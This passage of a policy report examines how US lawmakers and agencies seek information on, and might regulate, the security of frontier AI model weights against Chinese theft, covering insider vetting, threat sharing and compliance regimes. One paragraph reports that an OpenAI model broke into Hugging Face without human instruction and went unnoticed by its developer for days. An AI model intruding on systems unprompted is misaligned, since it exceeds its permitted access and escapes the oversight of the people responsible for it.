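Senators Grassley and Banks asked the most detailed questions, in an April letter to nine companies that is posted on Banks's Senate website. They asked how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, how many people have such access to the weights, and how that number has changed. They also asked how many Chinese nationals the company employs, how many of them have access to the weights, and which roles the company does not let them hold. Other questions covered the weaknesses that all developers share, the company's policy on telling the government about a theft, and the help it would like. The letter also asked directly whether the company believed it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. The senators wanted written answers by 26 May.

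Banks then wrote to five senior administration officials. In the letter, dated 13 May and reprinted in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked which incidents companies should have to report immediately and what the government needs to know about a model before anyone outside the company can use it. He also asked what would happen if a company decided, "for financial or political reasons", to stop sharing information under a voluntary agreement.

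On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about undisclosed models, which a company has trained but not announced. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) explains that the letter followed two incidents involving such models. In one, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face without any human telling it to, and OpenAI did not realise its model was responsible until several days after Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Banks asked Bessent how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models.

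Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the weights, and for details of the defences against such attempts, according to Alper's Reuters report in French, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The questions in the April letter were mostly about policies instead. The public record can't show whether thieves have tried and failed or have hardly tried at all, and a count of failed attempts would help to settle this.

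No company appears to have published a reply to Grassley and Banks or to Khanna, though some may have answered in private. Companies don't have to answer letters from members of Congress, although a committee can follow up with a subpoena. The letters are therefore good evidence of what lawmakers think they don't know, but no evidence of how well the companies could answer.

### What officials could do with the answers

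The letters cover most of what officials would need, though not all of it.

| What officials need to know | Decision it would help with | Who asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models exist and what they can do | How strongly to protect each model, and how soon to prepare for its release or theft | Banks, May and August |
| Which attackers the developer plans against | Whether to require, pay for or do without defence against leading states | Grassley and Banks, April |
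| Who can reach the weights | Whether to press the developer to cut access, or to trust it with military work | Grassley and Banks, April; Banks, October |
| Results of capability and security tests | Whether to accept the developer's own account of its models and defences | Banks, May (capability tests) |
| Incidents, including failed attempts | Whom to warn, and whether to act against the country responsible | All the letters in some form |
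| What the developer can't defend alone | Which kinds of help to fund | Grassley and Banks, April |

A thief would gain most from stealing a model in the months before its launch, and an official who first hears of it at launch has missed that period. A short notice before launch might be enough, stating that training has finished, roughly what the model can do and where its weights are. Banks also asked Bessent when companies expect their models to speed up AI research substantially. A forecast would give the government time to help protect those models.

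Anthropic's published standard excludes the most capable states from the attackers it covers. Officials need to know this so that they can decide what to do about the gap, rather than assume that the company has covered every attacker.

The number of people who can reach the weights matters because the risk from insiders grows with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year of stealing the weights because somebody has bribed, threatened or planted them. With n such people, the chance that at least one does so is

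1 − 0.999ⁿ

The combined risk is about 5% for 50 people and about 63% for 1,000. If better vetting halved each person's risk, the combined risk for 1,000 people would still be about 39%. A company that grows quickly can therefore become less safe even as its vetting improves, which is a good reason to ask, as the senators did, how the number of people has changed over time.

Officials need to know what those people could do as well as how many there are. In a letter of 7 October, Banks urged the Pentagon to ask developers which assets they consider most sensitive and how they control employees' access to them. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that he worried about sabotage as well as theft, because an insider could plant a hidden weakness in a system that American forces use.

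The letters' biggest gap is security testing. Grassley and Banks asked companies what they believed about their own defences but didn't ask for penetration test findings to support those beliefs, so a company could truthfully say it was confident and still be wrong.

Incident reports have to be fast to be useful, but even a fast report won't stop a theft. Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September that would make large Pentagon AI contractors report acute national security risks within 72 hours. A thief could finish copying a model long before that. A report can still let other developers look for the same intruder and give the government time to prepare for a model in hostile hands. The 72 hours would run from discovery, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), so a company that fails to notice a theft would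 have nothing to report.

The same bill would require contractors to report who has access to the weights and to confirm every 90 days that their information is still accurate. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts that have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has. A rule based on contracts can miss a developer that the Pentagon doesn't buy from. In May the department signed agreements with eight technology companies but not with Anthropic, with which it is in dispute over military uses of Claude.

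### The questions about Chinese employees

Grassley and Banks justified their questions about Chinese nationals by citing an April 2025 report. It found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese for recruitment as a matter of national policy, and that the Communist Party pressures Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese abroad who work on frontier AI. People with relatives or money in mainland China are especially exposed. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) noted that lawmakers were looking at insiders as well as hackers.

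This concern is as much about coercion as about loyalty. An engineer with parents in Shanghai may not want to help the ministry but still find it very hard to refuse. Chinese officials have much less leverage over a colleague whose family lives in Ohio. Ding's theft from Google also shows that an employee with business plans in China can do real damage, even without proof that the employee wants to help the Chinese state.

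But nationality is a crude measure of risk. It misses an American citizen who has gambling debts, or one whose grandparents live in Beijing, and it includes thousands of people no intelligence service has ever approached. The senators asked about Chinese citizens, while the report they cited was about ethnic Chinese, many of whom are Americans. The same reasoning could lead a nervous employer to judge people by their ancestry. US law generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage, after critics said it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent.

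Developers would also lose talent by excluding people. Mitch and colleagues point out that AI research relies heavily on highly skilled foreign-born researchers, and that requiring security clearances for sensitive roles could slow progress. Exclusion could even harm security, because researchers who leave take their knowledge of training methods with them, and some would go to Chinese competitors. Those who stay might hesitate to report an approach from the ministry if they expected to lose their jobs for it.

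A developer can address much of the espionage concern by basing its rules on roles rather than nationalities. Everyone who can copy the weights would go through the same checks, including questions about relatives, debts and contacts abroad, and anyone under pressure would have a safe way to report it. The checks will still exclude Chinese employees more often than others if they count relatives in China heavily. But the company would be judging each person's situation, and it could offer someone a different role instead of dismissing them.

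### Why developers hold back

The most obvious reason for a developer to withhold security details is that the details would help an attacker. A full answer to Grassley and Banks would reveal which employees the company watches most closely and, by implication, which it watches least. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to choose whom to recruit. Written answers to a senator's office aren't classified, and the office could publish them or a hacker could steal them.

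Sharing security information also carries legal risks for companies. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) said that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under antitrust and export control law. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, and export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it abroad. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also asked for clarity on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. A company's written admission that it can't stop Chinese state hackers could also become evidence in a lawsuit after a theft.

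Disclosure can also hurt a company commercially. If competitors hear about an unannounced model, they learn what is possible and roughly when to expect it. Customers who find out that a developer's defences have gaps may move to a rival that has the same gaps but hasn't disclosed them.

Developers may also worry about what the government might do with the information they share. On 12 June the administration suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) in August, senators warned that such a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, and that American companies were already overcorrecting in response. CyberScoop quotes their view that even justified interventions can do harm if the decisions behind them are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". The senators were mainly worried about customers, but a developer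 could also respond by telling officials as little as possible about its next model until it knows how they will use the information.

Companies volunteer information when it suits them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's February complaints about Chinese distillation, which Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) recounts, presented the companies as victims and supported action against their competitors. Companies don't gain in the same way from describing weaknesses in their own defences. They may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers or to avoid embarrassment over poor security, so an official who gets no answer can't tell whether a company is well defended.

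### Ways to share without publishing

Much of developers' reluctance to share security information is about who will see it, so they can give different audiences different amounts of detail. Knowing how many people have access to the weights is of little use to an attacker without their names. A developer could give a congressional committee the number and let a few officials with security clearances examine the names and the controls.

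Committees already work this way on related subjects. For their investigation of Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China obtained documents and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere. They also received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and researchers. In November they published a report with a separate classified annex. In May, according to the Homeland Security Committee, Anthropic gave members one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos in Congress. Members saw what the model could do, but couldn't judge from the demonstration how hard it would be to steal.

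Officials who learn of a weakness in a closed briefing can't mention it when they argue for a new rule, and voters have to trust that somebody is acting on what the officials heard. A company can also choose what to disclose unless the officials know enough to ask for the rest.

A protected channel is a legal arrangement that lets a company report something without being sued for it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats. Congress set the act to expire in September 2025, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* urged lawmakers to renew it because a lapse would make it harder for the government to see attacks on valuable data. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to clarify that the protection applies to AI developers and to weaknesses specific to AI. Even then, the act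 would help mainly with reports about attackers. A developer that wanted to describe its own missing defences, or an unannounced model, would need other assurances.

A summary rating reveals even less. A developer could report that its best model is at SL3 with four exceptions, and let an independent assessor confirm this without publishing the exceptions. Attackers would learn very little, since newspapers have already reported the approximate levels of OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could use such ratings to compare companies and see whether they were improving. They would still need to know which controls were missing to decide what help to offer, because gaps in staff controls call for different help than gaps in hardware controls.

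Developers can also share information with one another. According to Meserole, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are unique to the most advanced models. One company could then learn of a technique that thieves have already tried on another. Mitch and colleagues note that such exchanges can be quicker and more relevant than official ones, and that companies may be more willing to describe an incident to a small group of peers than to a regulator.

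But three of the companies that received the April letter, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, are not on the forum's list of members. Members would also be warning their competitors. And because the exchange is private, outsiders can't tell how often members report anything serious about their weights. Meserole nonetheless argued that policymakers should build on existing channels like this one and the voluntary ones that many developers have with CAISI, because a new institution would take years to earn the same trust.

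### Threat intelligence

What developers most need from intelligence agencies is an account of who is trying to steal from them and how. Mitch and colleagues divide this information into three levels:

- Strategic intelligence describes a country's aims, for instance whether China has made stealing weights a priority. Executives can use it to decide how much to spend on security.
- Operational intelligence describes a particular group's campaign and methods. Security managers can use it to decide which defences to strengthen.
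- Tactical intelligence consists of technical traces, such as the internet addresses an intruder uses. Security teams can search their systems for these immediately.

One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too little of the strategic assessment that only governments can provide. Others complained that official warnings were hard to act on and that too many agencies were involved. Mitch and colleagues therefore proposed a single agency as the main contact. They thought CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, or the NSA might be better suited than CAISI to work based on intelligence.

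Classification also makes it harder to share information with companies. The government can give security clearances to some of a company's staff, but they must read the material in secure rooms and can't pass it on to uncleared colleagues who run the affected systems. The alternative is a "tearline", a short version of a secret report that leaves out how the agency got the information. In an example from Mitch and colleagues, an intelligence agency learns of fake emails aimed at AI developers and writes a tearline, which the contact agency sends to the companies. Each company searches its systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The contact agency removes the companies' names, gives the combined results to the intelligence agencies, and sends further details to the companies that found traces. The government learns how far the campaign has spread, and the companies learn whether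 they were targeted.

Mitch and colleagues warn that more information can bury the few items that matter. They also say that industry has barely used many of the government's earlier sharing schemes. In a 2019 survey, fewer than a fifth of security staff who used threat intelligence said a government programme was their main source.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the government still devoted too few resources to protecting AI companies from spies. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the shift to counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), the White House has told security agencies to help protect AI but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence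 framework like the one it ordered for quantum research. It has moved faster on distillation. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the government agreed to share information with companies to help stop it.

### Government testers and technical help

Government teams of authorised attackers can test a developer's security in ways that most private firms can't. Some of them use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Russian or Chinese hackers. They can also spend longer on a test. Mitch and colleagues describe one in which CISA's team spent eight months on a federal agency's network, compared with two to three months for a typical commercial engagement. A state determined to steal a developer's weights would be willing to spend at least as long. The government already offers such tests free to defence suppliers and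 operators of critical infrastructure, and Mitch and colleagues suggest extending them to frontier developers.

These teams are in short supply. They have trouble keeping staff, the armed forces already want more of their time than is available, and CISA's team shrank after spending cuts in early 2025. Testing the nine companies on the senators' list one at a time, at eight months each, would take six years. Officials would have to choose which developers to test first, and would need the information about models and defences to choose well.

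The government can also pay for research that a single company has little reason to fund. Mitch and colleagues propose that agencies with large secure computing facilities build prototypes of a tamper-resistant device for weights and test confidential computing at the scale of a frontier data centre. Written guidance is cheaper. According to Legis1, section 6601 of the 2026 defence act directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft or sabotage by foreign states. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* reports that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly also proposed this in a separate bill. A House amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon write voluntary guidance on insider threats for its AI contractors within 180 days. Such guidance helps a company that wants to improve and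 doesn't know how, but does little if the company has decided the measures cost too much.

### Vetting staff

A company can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but it can't check an intelligence agency's files. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could check them for the company. It could give people in sensitive roles full security clearances, with continuing checks on their finances and criminal records. It could carry out parts of a clearance investigation without issuing a clearance, and tell the company what it found. Or it could return only a pass or fail for each name the company submits.

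Full security clearances are open only to US citizens, so a developer that required them would have to exclude its British and Indian researchers as well as its Chinese ones. A lighter investigation could cover foreigners, but it would need new legal authority. A pass-or-fail check has precedents in other industries. For example, when the government screened people with access to dangerous chemicals against its terrorism watchlist, it found at least ten with suspected terrorist links.

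False alarms are a serious problem, because real spies are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply for access to the weights and two of them work for a foreign service. A check that catches 70% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would produce, on average,

0.7 × 2 = 1.4 correct alarms and 0.02 × 998 ≈ 20 false ones

Only about one flagged person in 15 would be a spy, so a company that rejected everyone with a flag would mostly reject innocent people. It would also miss a spy about a third of the time. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, and limits on what each employee can do are still needed for people who pass. The problem is worse with a pass-or-fail check, because the company doesn't learn why someone failed and can't correct a mistake such as confusing two people with the same name.

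Mitch and colleagues list further drawbacks. The agency that handles clearances already has a backlog, and California restricts what employers may ask about criminal records. Databases of terrorists and foreign agents also won't identify an employee who is careless or who wants money. Background-check files are also valuable to spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the background investigation records of more than 21 million people. Similar files on everyone with access to frontier models would help spies decide whom to approach and how.

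### Letting the state into private systems

Most of this help requires a company to let government employees see its networks, staff records or weaknesses. Companies may worry that testers will come across customers' private data or trade secrets, interrupt work, or find faults that lead to new regulation. A larger worry is the power this access could give the government. A developer that shows NSA testers how to reach its weights has to trust that nobody in the agency will use the route later. The NSA breaks into computer systems as well as defending them, and it has its own uses for powerful models.

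This trust is harder to establish when the two sides are already in conflict. Anthropic and the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, are in a dispute over limits on using Claude for surveillance and warfare. A company that has refused to let the government use its model for certain purposes has good reason to be careful about giving officials a way to take it.

Closer ties could also make a break-in more dangerous. CSIS examined partnerships between AI companies and the national laboratories, some of which maintain the American nuclear arsenal. If an intruder who wanted only commercial secrets got into a shared system, officials might suspect an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons and respond much more forcefully than to an ordinary theft. Every new partner also adds another way in for a thief. CSIS still recommends treating frontier developers as critical infrastructure, which would entitle them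 to more threat intelligence and faster help after an attack.

Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises, known as purple teaming, in which government attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders. The company sees each step as it happens, so it can learn from the attack and stop it if the testers go too far. Both sides would agree beforehand on which systems are off limits and who may see the findings. A joint exercise is less realistic than a surprise attack because the defenders know it is coming. The company could also keep its weakest systems out of the exercise, so officials should treat a good result as evidence only about the systems tested.

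## Four ways to set security requirements

Government help does little for a developer that has decided not to spend money on security. To bring every leading developer up to a minimum standard, someone has to define adequate protection and be able to make companies provide it. How strict the standard is and whether it is compulsory are separate choices.

### Measures, attackers and thresholds

A prescriptive rule names the measure a developer must take. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains many. One requires each link between a developer's sites to have two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. An inspector can check this by looking, and the developer knows when it has complied. But a developer with a better method still has to buy the devices, and they don't stop an employee from copying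 files inside the building. Mitch and colleagues interviewed experts, some of whom warned that companies under such rules do only what is listed and assume they are secure. The payment card industry also has detailed rules, but it accepts a substitute measure if the business can show that it achieves the same objective.

An outcome-based rule states the required result and leaves the method open. Mitch and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, removing or altering model weights. One developer might comply with an isolated network and another with tamper-resistant hardware. American chemical facilities worked under 18 standards of this type, which suited them because sites differ so much. For example, a fence makes sense around a factory, but a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus would do better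 to control entry to that building.

Nobody can directly observe whether security measures have protected a developer's weights. A capable state might steal the weights without leaving a trace, and a developer that nobody has attacked looks the same as one that has repelled every attack. The regulator therefore has to judge the developer's written plan, and competent assessors may disagree about whether it is good enough.

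Under a risk-based rule, a more dangerous model needs more protection. Anthropic's policy takes this approach and requires the ASL-3 standard for some models. The company expects to need a higher standard, especially if AI progress accelerates dramatically. That standard would stop state attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic on this point but criticises the company for describing the necessary security vaguely, without a numerical threshold.

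A regulator needs some way to measure the danger. Mitch and colleagues use the number of calculations in training, with illustrative boundaries at 10²³ and 10²⁶. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common approximation is

calculations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

A model with 7 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens reaches the lower boundary, and one with a trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens reaches the upper one. The measure is easy to apply but can mislead, because distillation can produce a capable model with relatively little computation.

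Most real systems combine these types of rule. The chemical programme applied only to sites that held more than a certain quantity of a dangerous substance, and set outcomes those sites had to meet. The European Union's Code of Practice has developers define their own security goals in light of foreseeable threats, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider how specific each kind of AI requirement should be, and place weight security near the middle between general principles and detailed rules. Security controls are complicated, and nobody knows how well some of the newer ones work, which favours principles. But national security experts already know a great deal about stopping spies and could help regulators write fairly detailed rules. For frontier AI as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting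 mostly with principles under close supervision and adding detail later.

For SL3, some of that detail now exists in RAND's 262 controls. A regulator could therefore prescribe specific measures up to about SL3 and require outcomes above that level, where much of the technology is still missing. The details would be safer in a regulator's rules than in a statute, which usually takes longest to change. If Congress had written SL1's two-week deadline for software updates into law in 2024, that deadline would still apply, even though AI now finds flaws much faster.

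### What other industries have learned

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in how the United States enforces security in other industries. They studied compliance regimes, which set requirements, check whether firms meet them and penalise those that don't. They report reviewing seven, though their table lists eight, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defence contractors' data, cloud services for government, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025.

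Few interviewees worked at AI developers at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. There was also little public data on how secure the regulated firms were. The study therefore could not establish which kind of regime works best, but it gives better evidence of how regimes fail.

One way is to set standards without the legal authority to enforce them. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a body to write voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the body itself asked for stronger powers. Congress made the standards enforceable after an even larger blackout in 2003. Legal authority can also lapse. The law behind the chemical programme expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the programme's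 rules.

Regimes also fail when they lack money and staff. The health department enforces security rules for patient records at more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023 its investigative staff shrank by 30%, falling to 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies fell so far behind that some agencies used services it had not approved.

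Requirements also have to be proportionate to a firm's risk and resources. The cloud programme sorts services into three levels by how much harm a breach could do. But many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that defence security rules make it hard to compete for government contracts. Firms this small often have no security team to write the necessary plans.

Regulators usually give a firm a deadline to fix the problem, and reserve fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated failures. The US health department also lists every health-data breach affecting more than 500 people on a web page known as the "wall of shame". Such publicity works best where customers can switch to another firm.

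Neither governments nor industry bodies reliably kept their standards up to date and complete. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cyber security guidance for chemical plants, and the electricity industry's own standards left out some recognised good practices.

### The four approaches

Mitch and colleagues used these lessons to design three hypothetical regimes for AI developers. Their fourth approach has no compliance regime at all.

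| Approach | Who has authority | Developers covered | Reason to comply | Result of failing to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new regulator, created by Congress | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models, with lighter duties for others | Legal obligation | Deadlines, fines, suspension of training or release, public naming |
| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and the agency that approves cloud services | Those whose models federal agencies use | Government business | Suspension or loss of authorisation |
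| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Those that join | Reputation and a say in the standards | Public loss of certification |
| Self-regulation and collaboration | Nobody | Those that choose to take part | Commercial interest and government help | No formal penalty |

**Standards enforced by government.** Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator with a five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. All covered developers would have to take basic measures roughly equivalent to SL3. Those with the most powerful models would also have to achieve outcomes at around SL3 to SL4. A developer that failed an inspection might get 30 days to fix a critical fault and 90 days for a moderate one. Fines would start at $100,000 for a violation such as a late report. For a systemic failure, they would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day.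 Total fines would be capped at, for instance, 2% of annual revenue.

Fines on this scale might not change a large developer's decision. In the earlier example, security measures that cost $500 million saved the developer $240 million in expected losses, so it had no commercial reason to spend the other $260 million. If its revenue is $20 billion, its fines can't exceed $400 million. The threat of a fine makes the measures worth buying only if the developer thinks the chance of paying the maximum is at least

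$260 million ÷ $400 million = 65%

A developer might also wait for an inspector to find the fault, then use the 30 days to fix it. So the power to halt training is probably a stronger incentive than the fines.

The design would also burden small developers heavily. Read literally, the lowest tier would require a start-up with a small model to take the same basic measures as everyone else, at roughly SL3. Even OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly may not have reached that level. A workable version would need a much lighter bottom tier. Mitch and colleagues also worry that the government may lack the expertise to keep the rules current, and that developers who feel no ownership of the rules will do only the minimum.

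**Authorisation for federal use.** A developer would need authorisation before federal agencies could use its model, and would have to renew it after a set period, such as two years. The required security level would depend on the data: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement or critical infrastructure data, and SL5 for secret intelligence. The government could introduce this approach faster because it would rely on existing purchasing rules.

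If the reported ratings are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could qualify for the top two tiers today. The government would have to waive its rules or stop using their models for its most sensitive work. Developers could also give up federal business if the rules cost more than the contracts were worth.

Agencies already use some frontier models through approved cloud services, but this doesn't oblige the developers to apply the full set of controls to their own development systems. A thief could steal the weights from those systems instead of from the well-guarded government copy. index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models* describes an advocacy group's 2026 proposal to vet models for government contracts. The requirements would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power for frontier training, among others, so small contractors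 would avoid most of the burden.

**Industry certification.** A consortium would write the standards, accredit auditors and settle disputes, with government representatives attending but not voting. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules, and a public register would list the certified models. Developers know their own systems best, so they might choose cheaper and more effective measures than a regulator would.

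But a developer with poor security has the least reason to join, and the consortium might weaken its standards to attract it. The payment card industry has leverage because a shop that ignores its rules can lose the ability to take cards. AI has no obvious equivalent. Cloud providers could refuse to host developers without a certificate, but the largest providers are developers themselves and would be judging their competitors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts a role for private assessors only if the government approves them and keeps the power to act when they fail.

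**Self-regulation and collaboration.** Developers would decide how much security to adopt, and the government would help with standards, intelligence, testing and vetting. Protection would continue to vary between developers as much as their current promises do.

*AI Integrity* prefers voluntary standards to compulsory audits because companies could choose protections that fit their risks, and agencies could use the same standards when deciding what to buy. Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, told CPO Magazine that voluntary programmes can become requirements in practice, but that they work only when they create real accountability. Without that accountability, developers would have little reason to pay for defences against states.

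### How RAND rates them

Mitch and colleagues rated each approach on three criteria. One was how well the approach minimises the burden on industry. The table below reverses those ratings to show the burden itself.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
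| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation and collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, because nobody has tried any of the regimes on AI developers. Some are debatable even on the study's own evidence. For example, its more detailed comparison calls the burden of industry certification "moderate". The high score for government standards also depends on Congress passing the law, paying for enough inspectors and letting the regulator hire people who understand the technology. The law would achieve much less if the regulator were staffed like the health records programme.

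The security score mostly reflects how many developers an approach would reach. Authorisation for federal use has the stricter top tier, at SL5, but scores lower because a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government.

### A few firms that change quickly

The AI industry is much smaller than most of the industries in the study. Sixty investigators for a million health organisations is about one for every 17,000. The same number could give each of the nine companies on Grassley and Banks's list a team of six or seven. Each team could get to know its developer's systems and negotiate a plan with the company, as inspectors did with chemical plants.

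Because there are so few firms, the rules can also apply to the company rather than to particular models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers as entities. This would remove the need to decide whether each new model crosses a threshold before protecting its weights. It would also work for undisclosed models, since the developer's duties would not depend on a release.

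But each firm also matters more. A health regulator can penalise one clinic without weakening the health system. If the government suspended training at one of two or three leading developers, it would reduce the American lead that the rules are meant to protect. The developers know this, so they may doubt that a regulator would ever do it.

Giving firms time to fix their faults also suits AI security poorly. It works where a firm can repair most of the damage, but a developer can't recover stolen weights, and a thief needs much less than 30 days to copy them. An AI regulator would need the power to order the most exposed systems offline immediately, while allowing more time to fix lesser faults.

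NIST also develops standards slowly, through public drafts and consultation, while developers release new models every few months. NIST has begun a pilot project to produce early drafts faster, but Mitch and colleagues warn that haste could lock in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

### The dispute over compulsory rules

Arnold argues for treating the most dangerous models like military secrets. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, and developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose their safety tests while keeping the weights secret. For high-risk models, the government would audit the data centres, vet the staff and classify both the models and the methods for building them. It would share the cost through partnerships with developers. Arnold rejects Amodei's proposal for compulsory transparency as insufficient, because publishing a safety plan doesn't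 prevent espionage.

Others, including Neuberger, have called for mandatory security requirements without going that far. Representative Lori Trahan said AI companies should not operate "on the honor system" and called for mandatory security frameworks and outside audits, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies publish, within six months, a scale of AI hazards with safeguards for each level, much as the government already does for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

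Some developers accept the principle. OpenAI published *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* on 2 June 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI security (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It calls on the federal government to build on existing voluntary commitments and state laws. OpenAI wants yearly outside audits and protection for unreleased weights, according to longform.social. A common rule would let a developer spend more on security without losing business to American rivals that spend less. It could also suit OpenAI because a large company can more easily afford to comply.

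Opponents say that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. President Trump gave this reason for rescinding an order that made developers share safety test results with the government, according to Loesel's *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) mainly opposes making companies get permission before they release a model, and proposes instead giving CAISI more money to test models and work with developers. That objection is weaker against rules on weight security, since a developer can guard its weights without waiting for approval to release a model.

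Security rules can still slow research, and whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much theft they prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule slows American developers by 10% for a year, which costs them 1.2 months of progress, and that a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead. On average, the rule saves more of the lead than it costs only if it cuts that year's chance of theft by more than

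1.2 ÷ 7 ≈ 17 percentage points

If the slowdown is only 3%, a cut of about five points is enough. Counting the damage from attacks with a stolen model would make the rule easier to justify. But a thief short of chips would gain less than the whole lead, making the rule harder to justify. Supporters and opponents of compulsory rules disagree about all these quantities, and nobody has measured them well.

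The objection about small firms is easier to meet, because the regulator could exempt companies below a spending threshold. But this would also exempt a start-up that trains an unusually capable model on a small budget, so the regulator would need the power to apply the rules to it anyway.

The fear that requirements will lock in outdated practice is better supported, as the decade-old guidance for chemical plants shows. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes federal standards that can never fall below a level already set, under a law that expires after nine years unless Congress renews it. This would stop companies from lobbying to weaken the standards, but could make it harder to drop a measure that had stopped working. The regulator could avoid that problem by fixing the level of protection permanently but the list of measures only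 until its next review.

Arnold's strongest argument for acting early is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* also says that even developing the option to secure some weights against states could take years, and suggests several agencies may need to work on it together. A law passed after a major theft could force developers to install better software controls within months, but secure buildings and new chips would take longer. Congress could therefore require developers to prepare for SL4 or SL5 now, and decide later whether to make them operate at that level. This would cost much less than imposing the full restrictions today, though developers would still pay for some protection they might never need.

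## The rules and commitments that now exist

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI developers to protect their weights or report a theft. California and the European Union have binding rules that cover parts of this, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. Everything else is a voluntary commitment, an executive action or a bill.

### Early promises and a withdrawn export rule

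In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, give access only to staff whose jobs required it, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. Eight more companies joined in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights. Neither text specified which attackers a company should be able to stop or required companies to report thefts, and companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

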